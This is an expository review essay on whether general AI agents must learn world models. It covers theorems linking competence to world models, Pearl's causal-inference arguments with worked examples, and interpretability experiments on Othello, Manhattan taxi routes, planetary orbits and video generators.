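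Lu and colleagues expect a general agent to have accurate knowledge only in places. An agent that shops online must know exactly how to log in and pay, but can be quite wrong about pages it never visits. They therefore test one transition at a time instead of requiring competence everywhere. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its policy must encode the transition's probability accurately. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, their limit on the error is 0.032 at a depth of 101, about half that of Richens and colleagues. At a depth of 1,001 it is 0.027, slightly worse than Richens and colleagues' 0.022, because part of Lu and colleagues' limit doesn't shrink with depth.

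They tried this in a maze with 625 positions. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed the test, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it.

An important weakness of the method is that the tester must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes. Testers can therefore use it to audit an agent in a simulator, but not to discover facts about an unfamiliar world. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. So we can't tell from behaviour alone whether such an agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a good one.

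The theorem's condition also fits AGI poorly because it requires the agent to be competent in an environment from the start. The robot has to press a button before its first grip. A person with an unfamiliar gripper would try it a few times first. If general intelligence is the ability to learn new tasks quickly, as the ARC Prize foundation holds, an AGI could enter a new environment without a model of it and fail the condition. The theorem would apply only once the agent had become good at long goals there. It therefore supports the claim that an AGI must be able to acquire world models, but doesn't show that it must have a complete one in advance.

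### What is left of Brooks's position

The result on immediate goals partly supports Brooks, because his robot Allen mostly reacted to what its sensors detected at that moment. The main theorem doesn't apply to Allen, which had no way to receive a new goal. But the theorem is a problem for Brooks's larger claim that every kind of intelligence could grow out of such reactions.

Lu and colleagues' work weakens this conclusion. Brooks accepted that his robots might contain partial models of the world, and an agent that accurately knows only the transitions it relies on fits that description quite well. But he can't easily maintain that an agent could keep getting better at long and varied goals without encoding more and more about its environment.

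### What it means for building a separate model

If anything, the theorem weakens the claim that engineers must build a world model as a separate component, because even a robot trained purely by model-free reinforcement learning would have an implicit world model once it met the theorem's conditions.

Richens and colleagues instead think the result favours explicitly model-based designs such as LeCun's. They say that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which removes a key motivation for model-free methods, avoiding the difficulty of learning a model. In their view, explicitly model-based designs can tackle that problem directly and may need less data. This argument about efficiency is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't compare how much data or computing power different methods need to reach the same competence.

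A separate world model also has practical advantages. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that language-model agents have pieces of a world model scattered across prompts, weights, databases, tools and control software, which makes the model hard to inspect or update. If a shop changes its returns policy, an engineer can correct one entry in an explicit model, whereas the old policy might remain in several parts of a scattered one.

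In principle, engineers could get the benefits of a separate model by extracting one from a capable agent. Richens and colleagues suggest doing this for safety, so that people could check an agent's plans against a model at least as good as the agent's abilities imply. But the procedure estimates one probability at a time. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so with ten actions there are roughly 10 trillion combinations of state, action and outcome. Even with an efficient search that needs only six queries per combination and runs a million queries a second, extraction would take about two years. Richens and colleagues leave faster methods to future work, so for now training a separate world model is usually easier than extracting one.

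## Whether the model must be causal

The transition function predicts the effects of an agent's own actions, but not necessarily the effects of changes made by others. Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that human-level intelligence requires both kinds of prediction. He held that the learning systems of the time worked almost entirely from statistics, and that passive observation can't reveal the effect of a change "regardless of how big the data".

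Suppose a machine has two warning lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and their states match 80% of the time. We want to know whether Y will be on if someone forces X on.

| Wiring | Chance Y is on when X happens to be on | Chance Y is on when someone forces X on |
|---|---|---|
| X switches Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y switches X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A hidden fault switches both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Someone could watch the lights for a century and still not know which wiring the machine has, because all three produce the same records.

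### Causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network represents the missing information. It has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no loops, and it gives the probabilities of each variable's values for every setting of its direct causes. Multiplying these gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(vₙ | its direct causes)

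Forcing a variable to take some value deletes that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged. If X switches Y, the product is P(x) × P(y | x). Forcing X on deletes P(x) and leaves P(y | x), which gives a probability of 0.8 that Y is on. If Y switches X, the product is P(y) × P(x | y). Forcing X on then deletes P(x | y), and the probability that Y is on stays at 0.5.

A causal model with the right arrows can use observations to predict the effect of an action that nobody has tested. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease, and doctors mostly treat the severe cases.

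| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get the treatment | 20% | 80% |
| Recover with treatment | 90% | 50% |
| Recover without treatment | 80% | 40% |

Overall, 58% of treated patients recover and 72% of untreated ones do, so the treatment looks harmful. But if severity affects both treatment and recovery, and nothing else does, we can average over severity instead:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, severity) × P(severity)

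Here "do" means that someone imposes the treatment regardless of how ill the patient is. The result is 70% with treatment and 60% without, so the treatment helps. This calculation depends on the arrows, because averaging over severity would give the wrong answer if the treatment itself had changed how severe the disease was. Pearl points out that in a network like this one, where every variable connects to every other, no observations can test whether the arrows are right.

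Observing a third variable can sometimes reveal the direction of causation, but only with the help of assumptions. Suppose a bell rings when at least one of two switches is on. The switches are independent, so knowing the position of one doesn't normally help predict the other. Once the bell has rung, though, finding one switch off means the other must be on. Assuming there are no hidden causes and the pattern isn't a coincidence, the switches must affect the bell and not the reverse.

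### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Pearl's argument shows that some questions require causal knowledge, but it leaves open whether an agent could act well without answering them, by relying on a neural network's other inductive biases. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that those biases are not enough for an agent to cope with a wide range of changes.

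In their setup, an agent sees part of its environment, makes a decision and gets a score. Then someone changes the environment by fixing, shifting or flipping a variable, or by choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows what the change is but can't practise afterwards. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment, which may have cured certain diseases and caused side effects. The doctor can't make random decisions at first to see who gets better.

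They prove three theorems:

- If an agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the full causal network of everything that affects its score, including variables it never sees. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one where a variable changes how spread out the results are but never their average.
- If the agent's regret never exceeds some small limit, its decisions determine an approximate network. The errors grow in proportion to the limit. Weak causal links may be missing, but no false ones appear.
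- An accurate network is enough to find the best decisions for any way of scoring the same variables, after any of these changes. A slightly inaccurate network leads to slightly higher regret.

The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition for the first of these. To keep its score up when things change, an agent must know how the score's direct causes affect the score, what affects those causes, and so on back through the chain.

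Like the proof about long-term goals, this one derives probabilities from the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent can't see the warning lights and earns a point for guessing correctly whether Y is on. We tell it that someone will force X on with probability q, and will otherwise force Y off. If X switches Y, then Y is on with probability 0.8q, so "on" is the better guess once q exceeds 0.625. If X has no effect on Y, the probability is 0.5q, so "off" is the better guess for any q below 1. At q = 0.8, a single guess therefore shows whether X affects Y, because the best guess is "on" if it does and "off" if it doesn't.

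An agent that may lose up to 0.1 points on average could switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875. We would then estimate the 0.8 as between 0.73 and 0.89, which is still far from 0.5. But if forcing X on raised the chance that Y is on from 0.50 to only 0.52, this agent's guesses might not reveal the link.

### How far the theorems reach

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. They allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected score between its two options. The method still identified which variable affected the other about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

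The agent in this test was a simulation that calculated the best decision, but chose at random whenever the worse option was within the limit. The method also started with the list of variables and the scoring rule. So, like the experiment on long-term goals, this experiment tests whether we can read a model from an agent's decisions, not whether ordinary training produces one.

A stricter condition is that the agent's decision can't affect the rest of the environment, which is true of labelling an X-ray but not of driving a car. The agent must also cope with every possible way of fixing, shifting or flipping every variable, which no doctor could do. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge, much like the patchy world model that Lu and colleagues expect a general agent to have. The theorems also don't cover some changes, such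 as the appearance of a completely new variable.

The theorems also depend on the ban on practice, as the theorem about long-term goals did. If an agent can experiment after each change, they imply only that its original data and all its later experience together contain the causal network.

The theorems also imply a limit on what training can achieve. If the data are compatible with several wirings of the warning lights, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes when somebody forces X on. This applies to LeCun's JEPA as much as to a language model, because the limit comes from the data, not the architecture. Data that rule out some of the wirings would help. For example, if X comes on more often when somebody forces Y on, Y must affect X.

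### Agents that change their surroundings

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the condition that the agent's decision can't affect its environment. This matters because most agents, including robots, are meant to change their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan also prove that, under certain conditions, one adaptable agent's decisions provide enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

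*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, gives the example of an AI that controls a garden sprinkler. The AI knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gains points if the grass is wet and loses some for using the sprinkler. If we tell it that a drought has stopped all rain, it should stop counting on rain in the rainy months. An AI that had learned only which months go with sprinkling would still leave the sprinkler off in those months.

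The workshop paper's assumptions are demanding. The agent must make the best decision after every change, and whoever studies it must already know how its decisions directly affect other variables. In the garden example, they would have to know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass, and could then use the agent's decisions to learn how likely rain is each month. The method therefore assumes that the part of the causal model closest to the agent's own actions is already known. The transition function covers that part, so the theorem about long-term goals partly fills the gap, though its conditions are different.

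### New goals and new environments

In their 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals in an environment it knows.

Suppose pressing a button resets both warning lights at random, with the same 80% agreement as before. An agent that wants both on succeeds 40% of the time, so it needs 2.5 presses on average. It can plan for any other combination just as well, without knowing how the lights are wired. Now somebody forces X on permanently. If X switches Y, each press succeeds 80% of the time and the agent needs an average of 1.25 presses. If Y switches X, each press succeeds 50% of the time and it needs two. If calling an engineer takes as much time as 1.6 presses, the agent should press the button in the first case and call the engineer in the second. It can't work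 out which case it is in from its original transition function, because that function is the same for both wirings.

The gap depends on what the agent can do. If it could force X on itself, that would be one of its actions, and the transition function would include the result. Yamin and colleagues observe that an agent's action is already an intervention. A robot that can poke, block and unplug things will therefore learn more about causes from its transition function than one that can only press a single button. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent with many goals must have.

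This distinction strengthens Pearl's case if AGI means competence in unfamiliar places, because a person who moves to a new job or country faces changed conditions as well as new goals. The distinction matters less for a machine that stays in one factory.

### Whether a system can learn causes from text

Language models seem the least likely to learn a causal model, since they learn from recorded text and don't act during pretraining. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models can't be causal. They attributed apparent successes to causal facts already stated in the text. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can repeat the claim without working it out.

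They formalise this with a "meta structural causal model", whose variables encode causal facts about other causal models. In the warning-light example, an ordinary causal model has variables for whether X and Y are on, while a meta model could have a variable for whether X switches Y. Documents that mention this fact also tend to contain related words, so a language model can learn the fact as an association. Their experiments suggested that the language models of 2023 were weak even at reciting causal facts.

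That is a plausible account of how a model answers questions about smoking, but it also implies that a system can get causal information through ordinary association. If a manual reports that Y turned on in 80 of 100 trials when X was forced on, anyone who reads it learns the effect of an intervention without touching the machine. The impossibility result about passive observation doesn't apply, because the manual describes an experiment that somebody else did.

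Pearl came to accept part of this. In the interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Amstat News, 2023), he reconsidered his argument because the text that language models train on may contain causal information. The blog post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* welcomes the change and lists several ways a powerful learner could pick up causality: by acting and observing the results, by reading abstract descriptions of causes, or by studying records of what other agents knew, decided and did, and what happened next.

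The records need to include what those agents knew. In the hospital example, a table of treatments and recoveries makes the treatment look harmful. If each record also shows how ill the patient was, a reader who understands why the doctors chose as they did can recover the true figures of 70% and 60%. Text often includes this kind of explanation, but a video of the same ward might not.

Repeating known causal facts still falls well short of discovering new ones. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents purely to imitate recordings of an expert who ran experiments to find out what affected what and then used the results. When the agents could act for themselves, they applied the same strategy to causal links that had never appeared in training. Language models could also generalise such strategies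 from a few worked examples with explanations.

This result is the best reply to the parrot argument, because an agent can't recite a causal link it has never come across. It shows that passive training can teach a method for discovering causes. The agent still has to run the experiment, so the result doesn't contradict Pearl's point about the warning lights. A language model can experiment by running code or operating equipment, but not by answering from memory alone.

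Pearl still doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and he discussed why with Sam Harris in January 2026, in the podcast episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*. A post quoted in *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) summarises his view that making the models bigger won't remove their mathematical limits. He argues that language models learn about treatments from what doctors wrote about hospital data, not from the data itself, and that those doctors already had a causal model in mind.

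This is a fair complaint about discovery, since a system that reads only interpretations will tend to inherit the doctors' mistakes. But it is a weak argument that language models can't acquire causal knowledge. By Pearl's own reasoning, the raw table of treatments and recoveries is misleading without causal assumptions, and the doctors' interpretations contain those assumptions. Engineers can also give a language model both the table and the interpretations.

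### What tests of causal reasoning measure

Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models had set records on causal reasoning benchmarks, and that researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning. Researchers have since reported human-like abilities on more benchmarks, including reasoning about counterfactuals and planning interventions. But many of these benchmarks ask about familiar subjects. A question about smoking, tar and cancer, for example, tests memory at least as much as reasoning.

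A better test would use unfamiliar names and change the causal structure while keeping the wording almost the same. We could tell a model that "zeps" and "dax" agree 80% of the time, adding in one version that zeps produce dax and in the other that dax produce zeps. A model that answers 0.8 and 0.5 when asked about forcing zeps has used the causal direction, because it has no facts about zeps to recall. It may well have learned the method from a textbook, as most people do. High scores on familiar questions could come from either this ability or good recall, so they are weaker evidence than they look. They also don't show that language models can't learn causal relations, although *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) still follows Pearl in holding that view.

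Controlled experiments avoid the problem of familiar subjects by generating their own data. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial sequences. They tested whether the networks learned which variables stop being informative about each other once other variables are known. This kind of pattern identified the bell as the effect of the two switches. The networks learned it well enough to rank outcomes from more to less likely, but not to get the exact probabilities right.

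The order of events gives such a system another clue, since effects don't come before their causes. The clue is imperfect, because a rooster crows before sunrise without causing it. The experiment therefore shows that transformers can learn some of the information needed to discover causes, but not that today's chatbots use it to do so.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tests whether engineers should supply the causal graph. It compares world models that have the correct graph with similar ones that don't, all trained on recordings of several agents acting together. When the models could observe everything and had matched training data, those without the graph did just as well in conditions outside their training. The graph helped when part of the environment was hidden, because it stopped errors from spreading. It also helped when the layout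 changed.

That is evidence against requiring a hand-written causal graph in every case, but for using one where the system can't see everything, as in most homes and hospitals. In a result that matters for robots, the paper also reports that models with only a limited number of interventions to learn from could not practically learn robust causal representations from raw sensor readings, where many signals change together.

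## Whether accurate prediction leads to the underlying laws

A system can predict well from a badly wrong model of the world. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted what people saw in the sky but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times. If neural networks can do the same, that undermines Sutskever's argument that predicting text well requires representing whatever produced it.

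Nobody can list the rules behind everything people write about, so researchers test whether accurate prediction leads to the underlying laws by studying small networks in worlds whose rules they know completely. The best-known tests use a board game, a street map and a simulated solar system.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole game so far.

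In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares in the order the players filled them, and the network had to predict the next one. It never saw a board or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

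They then looked for the board in the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. A more flexible probe got under 2% wrong in the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. The players swap roles after every move, so a weighted sum that picks out black discs on one turn picks out white ones on the next. Linear probes work well when they are trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

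The network also uses this board, which is why Beckmann and Queloz treat it as an example of understanding the state of a world. When Li and colleagues altered the network's record of one square, its predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves for the new position, compared with 2.68 if the network had ignored the change. The average was lower still, at 0.06, for positions that no legal game can reach, which can't have been in its training data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

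Researchers who later analyzed the original network found that one of the neurons it uses to compute the board follows a local rule. If somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when one of those discs has a different owner, and other rules correct the mistake in later layers. The researchers' best guess is that the network is a large collection of such local rules, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

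A programmer would write the rule for trapping discs once and apply it to every line on the board. The network gets nearly the same results, apparently without containing that rule. It still has an implicit world model, since it represents the state of the game and updates that representation after each move. But if we enlarged the board to 10 by 10, the programmer's rule would still work, while rules tied to particular squares would not cover the new squares.

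### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Choosing legal moves can be a very weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

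They therefore propose two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. The distinction test checks whether the network, given routes to two different places, identifies the continuations that are possible from only one of them.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi trips in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each trip consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that varied as if to avoid traffic, and one from random walks.

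| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues created detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with another legal turn, from which it had to continue. Without detours, the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time, but with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, it failed on nearly all its trips.

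The researchers also tried to draw the street map that the routes implied. The map for the random-walk network included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with the same rate of random errors looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws.

The table shows that an incoherent map does not always make a network fragile. The random-walk network had an impossible map and a compression score of only 0.50, yet it handled detours almost perfectly until they became extremely frequent. With a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, 74% of its trips were still valid. Its training data included many turns that a sensible driver would not make, so it had been trained to continue from unusual places.

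The same thing happened with Othello. Li and colleagues' network, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression and played almost perfectly after forced moves. A second network, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 and failed in about 95% of its games when there was a 10% chance of forced moves. The random games outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to one, so the amount of training data may explain part of the gap. But it doesn't explain the taxi results. The network trained on traffic-avoiding routes had ten times as many trips as the one trained on shortest routes and did slightly worse on detours.

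Later work suggests that some of the failures occur because the network loses track of its position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examines the taxi experiment and finds that this happens on the rides created by the compression test, which are unlike those in training. The further away the destination was, the more illegal moves the network made and the lower its compression score fell, with a correlation of −0.957 between the two. A low score may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar rides, which makes it weaker evidence that the network has a wrong map of the streets it usually takes.

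Teoh and colleagues offer a reason why transformers are prone to this. An older kind of network that reads one direction at a time has to carry some summary of where it is after 40 turns. A transformer can look back at all 40 directions, so nothing in its training pushes it to keep a compact record of its position. They add a second training task, in which the network must predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if a network does both tasks perfectly, its state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that another remedy, training a network to predict several tokens at once, can create illegal shortcuts, because it rewards reaching the right destination without checking the streets in between.

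### Planets without gravity

Planetary motion is the classic case of prediction leading to a law. Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravity then explained why the orbits were ellipses and also applied to problems that had nothing to do with planets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would take the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, rounding each coordinate to one of 7,000 values so that it could serve as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error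 from assuming the planet had not moved.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict this force. If its predictions of the orbits already relied on the law, a small number of examples should have been enough. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

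In a larger version of the experiment, with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers took five samples of the network's predicted forces and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit each one. The program produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Under that formula, moving a planet twice as far from its star would leave the force on it unchanged, whereas under Newton's law the force would fall to a quarter.

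A planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly changes its orbit, so the network couldn't have worked out the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore made the test fairer by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. If the force is 8 units at one distance, it must be 2 units at twice that distance, whatever the masses are. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law on all five samples.

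However, the search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so the cosines in the strange formulas may come as much from the search as from the network. When predictions follow no simple law, the search will also find different formulas for different samples. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network did not use Newton's law, but only weak evidence that it had learned five other laws.

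### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates when it learns something new. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* illustrates their simplest example with a frog that calls out "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves along a row of lily pads. The state is the pad the frog is on.

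1. Assign each pad a label of 0 or 1 at random. For instance, pads 1 and 4 might get 1 and the others 0.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples, each pairing a list of the frog's calls with the label of the pad where it ended up.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other lists of calls.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that sorts the lists by pad will always give the same label to two lists that end on the same pad, but will do so only about half the time for two lists that end on different pads. The probe scores each of these properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

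With five lily pads, the transformer's predicted next calls were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling different pads apart. Its scores in Othello were 0.70 and 0.62, respectively. The other types of network in the study did better on the lily pads but also struggled with Othello.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to confuse states with the same legal next moves than states with different ones. On a row of five pads, for example, the frog can move either way from pads 2, 3 and 4, so those three states allow the same next moves. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly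 the right next moves.

This makes sense because the networks were trained to predict the next move, which rewards distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. A partly wrong representation of the board can be good enough for that, but not for other tasks, such as counting each player's discs.

The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a network can represent the board and use it to choose moves. A network can contain information without relying on it when learning a new task from 100 examples. With more data, the board information does seem to help. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned transformers to predict which player had more discs. One pretrained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. That difference would be hard to explain if the pretrained one had learned only a list of legal moves.

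### Recovering Newton's forces

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network had failed because of a few design choices, and they changed three of them.

The first was the rounding of coordinates into tokens. A network starts with no information that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501, and has to learn this from data, as it would learn that two words are related. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the tokens' representations with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four blurry clusters. A network that can't locate a planet precisely will have difficulty computing the planet's distance from the star, which it needs to calculate the force.

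Liu and colleagues studied this problem with simple waves. For D training tokens and V possible values, they found that the quality of the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

so doubling the data cut the shortfall by about 55%, and halving the number of values cut it by about 60%. But fewer values also mean coarser positions. The simpler solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

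That caused a second problem. Small errors accumulated when the network fed its own predictions back in, and planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, predicting numbers worked better than predicting tokens at every dataset size they tried.

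The network still didn't represent forces precisely, so the researchers made a third change and limited how many past positions it could use. With a context of 100 positions, the network learned something like Kepler's description. A linear probe could recover the measurements of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With a context of two positions, it learned something like Newton's description, and the probe could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

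Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines how a path bends. If a is the acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

For example, suppose a planet moves around the Sun in a circular orbit of radius 1, where gravity produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. In a straight line it would next reach (1.020, 0.199), but it actually reaches (0.980, 0.199), which is 0.040 closer to the Sun in the first coordinate. To three decimal places, this difference equals the acceleration times Δt².

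Networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately than the network that represented forces, especially far into the future. A network given only two positions estimates the planet's speed from a single step, so if the latest position is off by 0.001, a straight-line forecast 50 steps ahead is off by about 0.05. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions averages out such errors.

The most important result in the dispute is that training and selecting networks for accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipses. That would be a sensible choice if orbits were never disturbed, and an ellipse is already a much deeper account than a curve drawn through points on a chart, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues. But after a disturbance such as a collision, an ellipse fitted to the planet's last 100 positions would be wrong for a long time, while the two-position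 rule would work again as soon as the network had seen two positions after the impact. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with Newton's mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation and didn't test it with disturbed orbits.

### Whether the fix supplied the answer by hand

Liu and colleagues say that their changes require little knowledge of the law. That is reasonable for the first two, because nearby places are similar and measurements are noisy in most physical systems. An engineer could make both assumptions without knowing the law of gravity. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* argues that a few such assumptions matter more here than extra data or larger models.

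The two-position context is harder to defend, because Liu and colleagues chose it knowing that Newton's law needs only the current and previous positions. This choice also made the force very likely to appear. In the example above, a straight-line guess differs from the right answer only by the acceleration times Δt². Any network that predicts accurately from two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force, so an R² of 0.999 is less surprising than it looks.

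They still left the network to learn from the orbits how strongly gravity pulls at each distance, without telling it that the pull falls with the square of the distance. But their planets all orbited stars with equally strong gravity, while the stars in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues had different masses. Two positions aren't enough to determine a star's mass. The network would need at least a third to see how sharply the path was bending.

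A scientist studying an unknown phenomenon could compare networks with many context lengths, but choosing the one with the lowest prediction error would mean rejecting the two-position network. The researchers also had to probe for the force to find it, so they had to know what they were looking for. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can represent Newton's forces under the right constraints, but not that such a transformer would lead anyone to a law they didn't already know.

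In November, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of help in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the tokens and trained an orbit network to also predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error in predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14. The reason is less clear, because a control network that learned to predict a quantity that changes along the orbit did much worse on average but still beat the angular-momentum network in two of the five runs.

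Here too, better accuracy did not guarantee physical consistency. The network with the lowest position error in the main comparison used the relative positions and motions of the bodies, but angular momentum drifted more in its forecasts than in those of the simpler network it improved on. Forces also remained difficult to predict. The best configuration raised the agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and that result came from a single pretraining run.

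Two other results are more encouraging. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a latent predictor trained on orbits without physical labels. The researchers compared the frequencies in its latent space with the sizes of the orbits and found that frequency was proportional to size to the power of −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's rule. Under that rule, a planet four times as far from its star takes eight times as long to orbit it. The test shows that the predictor preserved the regularity. However, the frequencies were already in the data, and the researchers, not the predictor, compared them with orbit size.

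The other result concerns simple oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, a transformer trained on their motion computed the matrix exponential, which a physicist would use to calculate later positions and speeds from the current ones. The researchers used causal tests as well as correlations, so this is better evidence than a successful probe. These oscillators are much simpler than planets, because the force on them grows in proportion to the distance from their resting position.

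### Video models

Video generators train on far more varied data, but the same question applies to them. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained generators on simulated shapes that moved at constant speed, collided or fell. The generators were almost perfect on situations like those in training, and they improved with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. They failed when speeds or sizes were outside the training range, and more data and larger networks didn't fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. For example, a ball could turn into a square if only squares had been that colour in training. Since no law of motion includes colour, this is good evidence that the generators were imitating their training examples.

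*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests how well video generators continue real footage of events such as falling dominoes and mixing liquids. Motamed and colleagues filmed each event twice and set 100% at the level of agreement between the two recordings. The best generator scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora produced some of the most realistic videos but had one of the lowest scores. The generators date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how current generators perform. The gap between realism and physical accuracy is still a good reason not to judge a video model's physics by how convincing its videos look.

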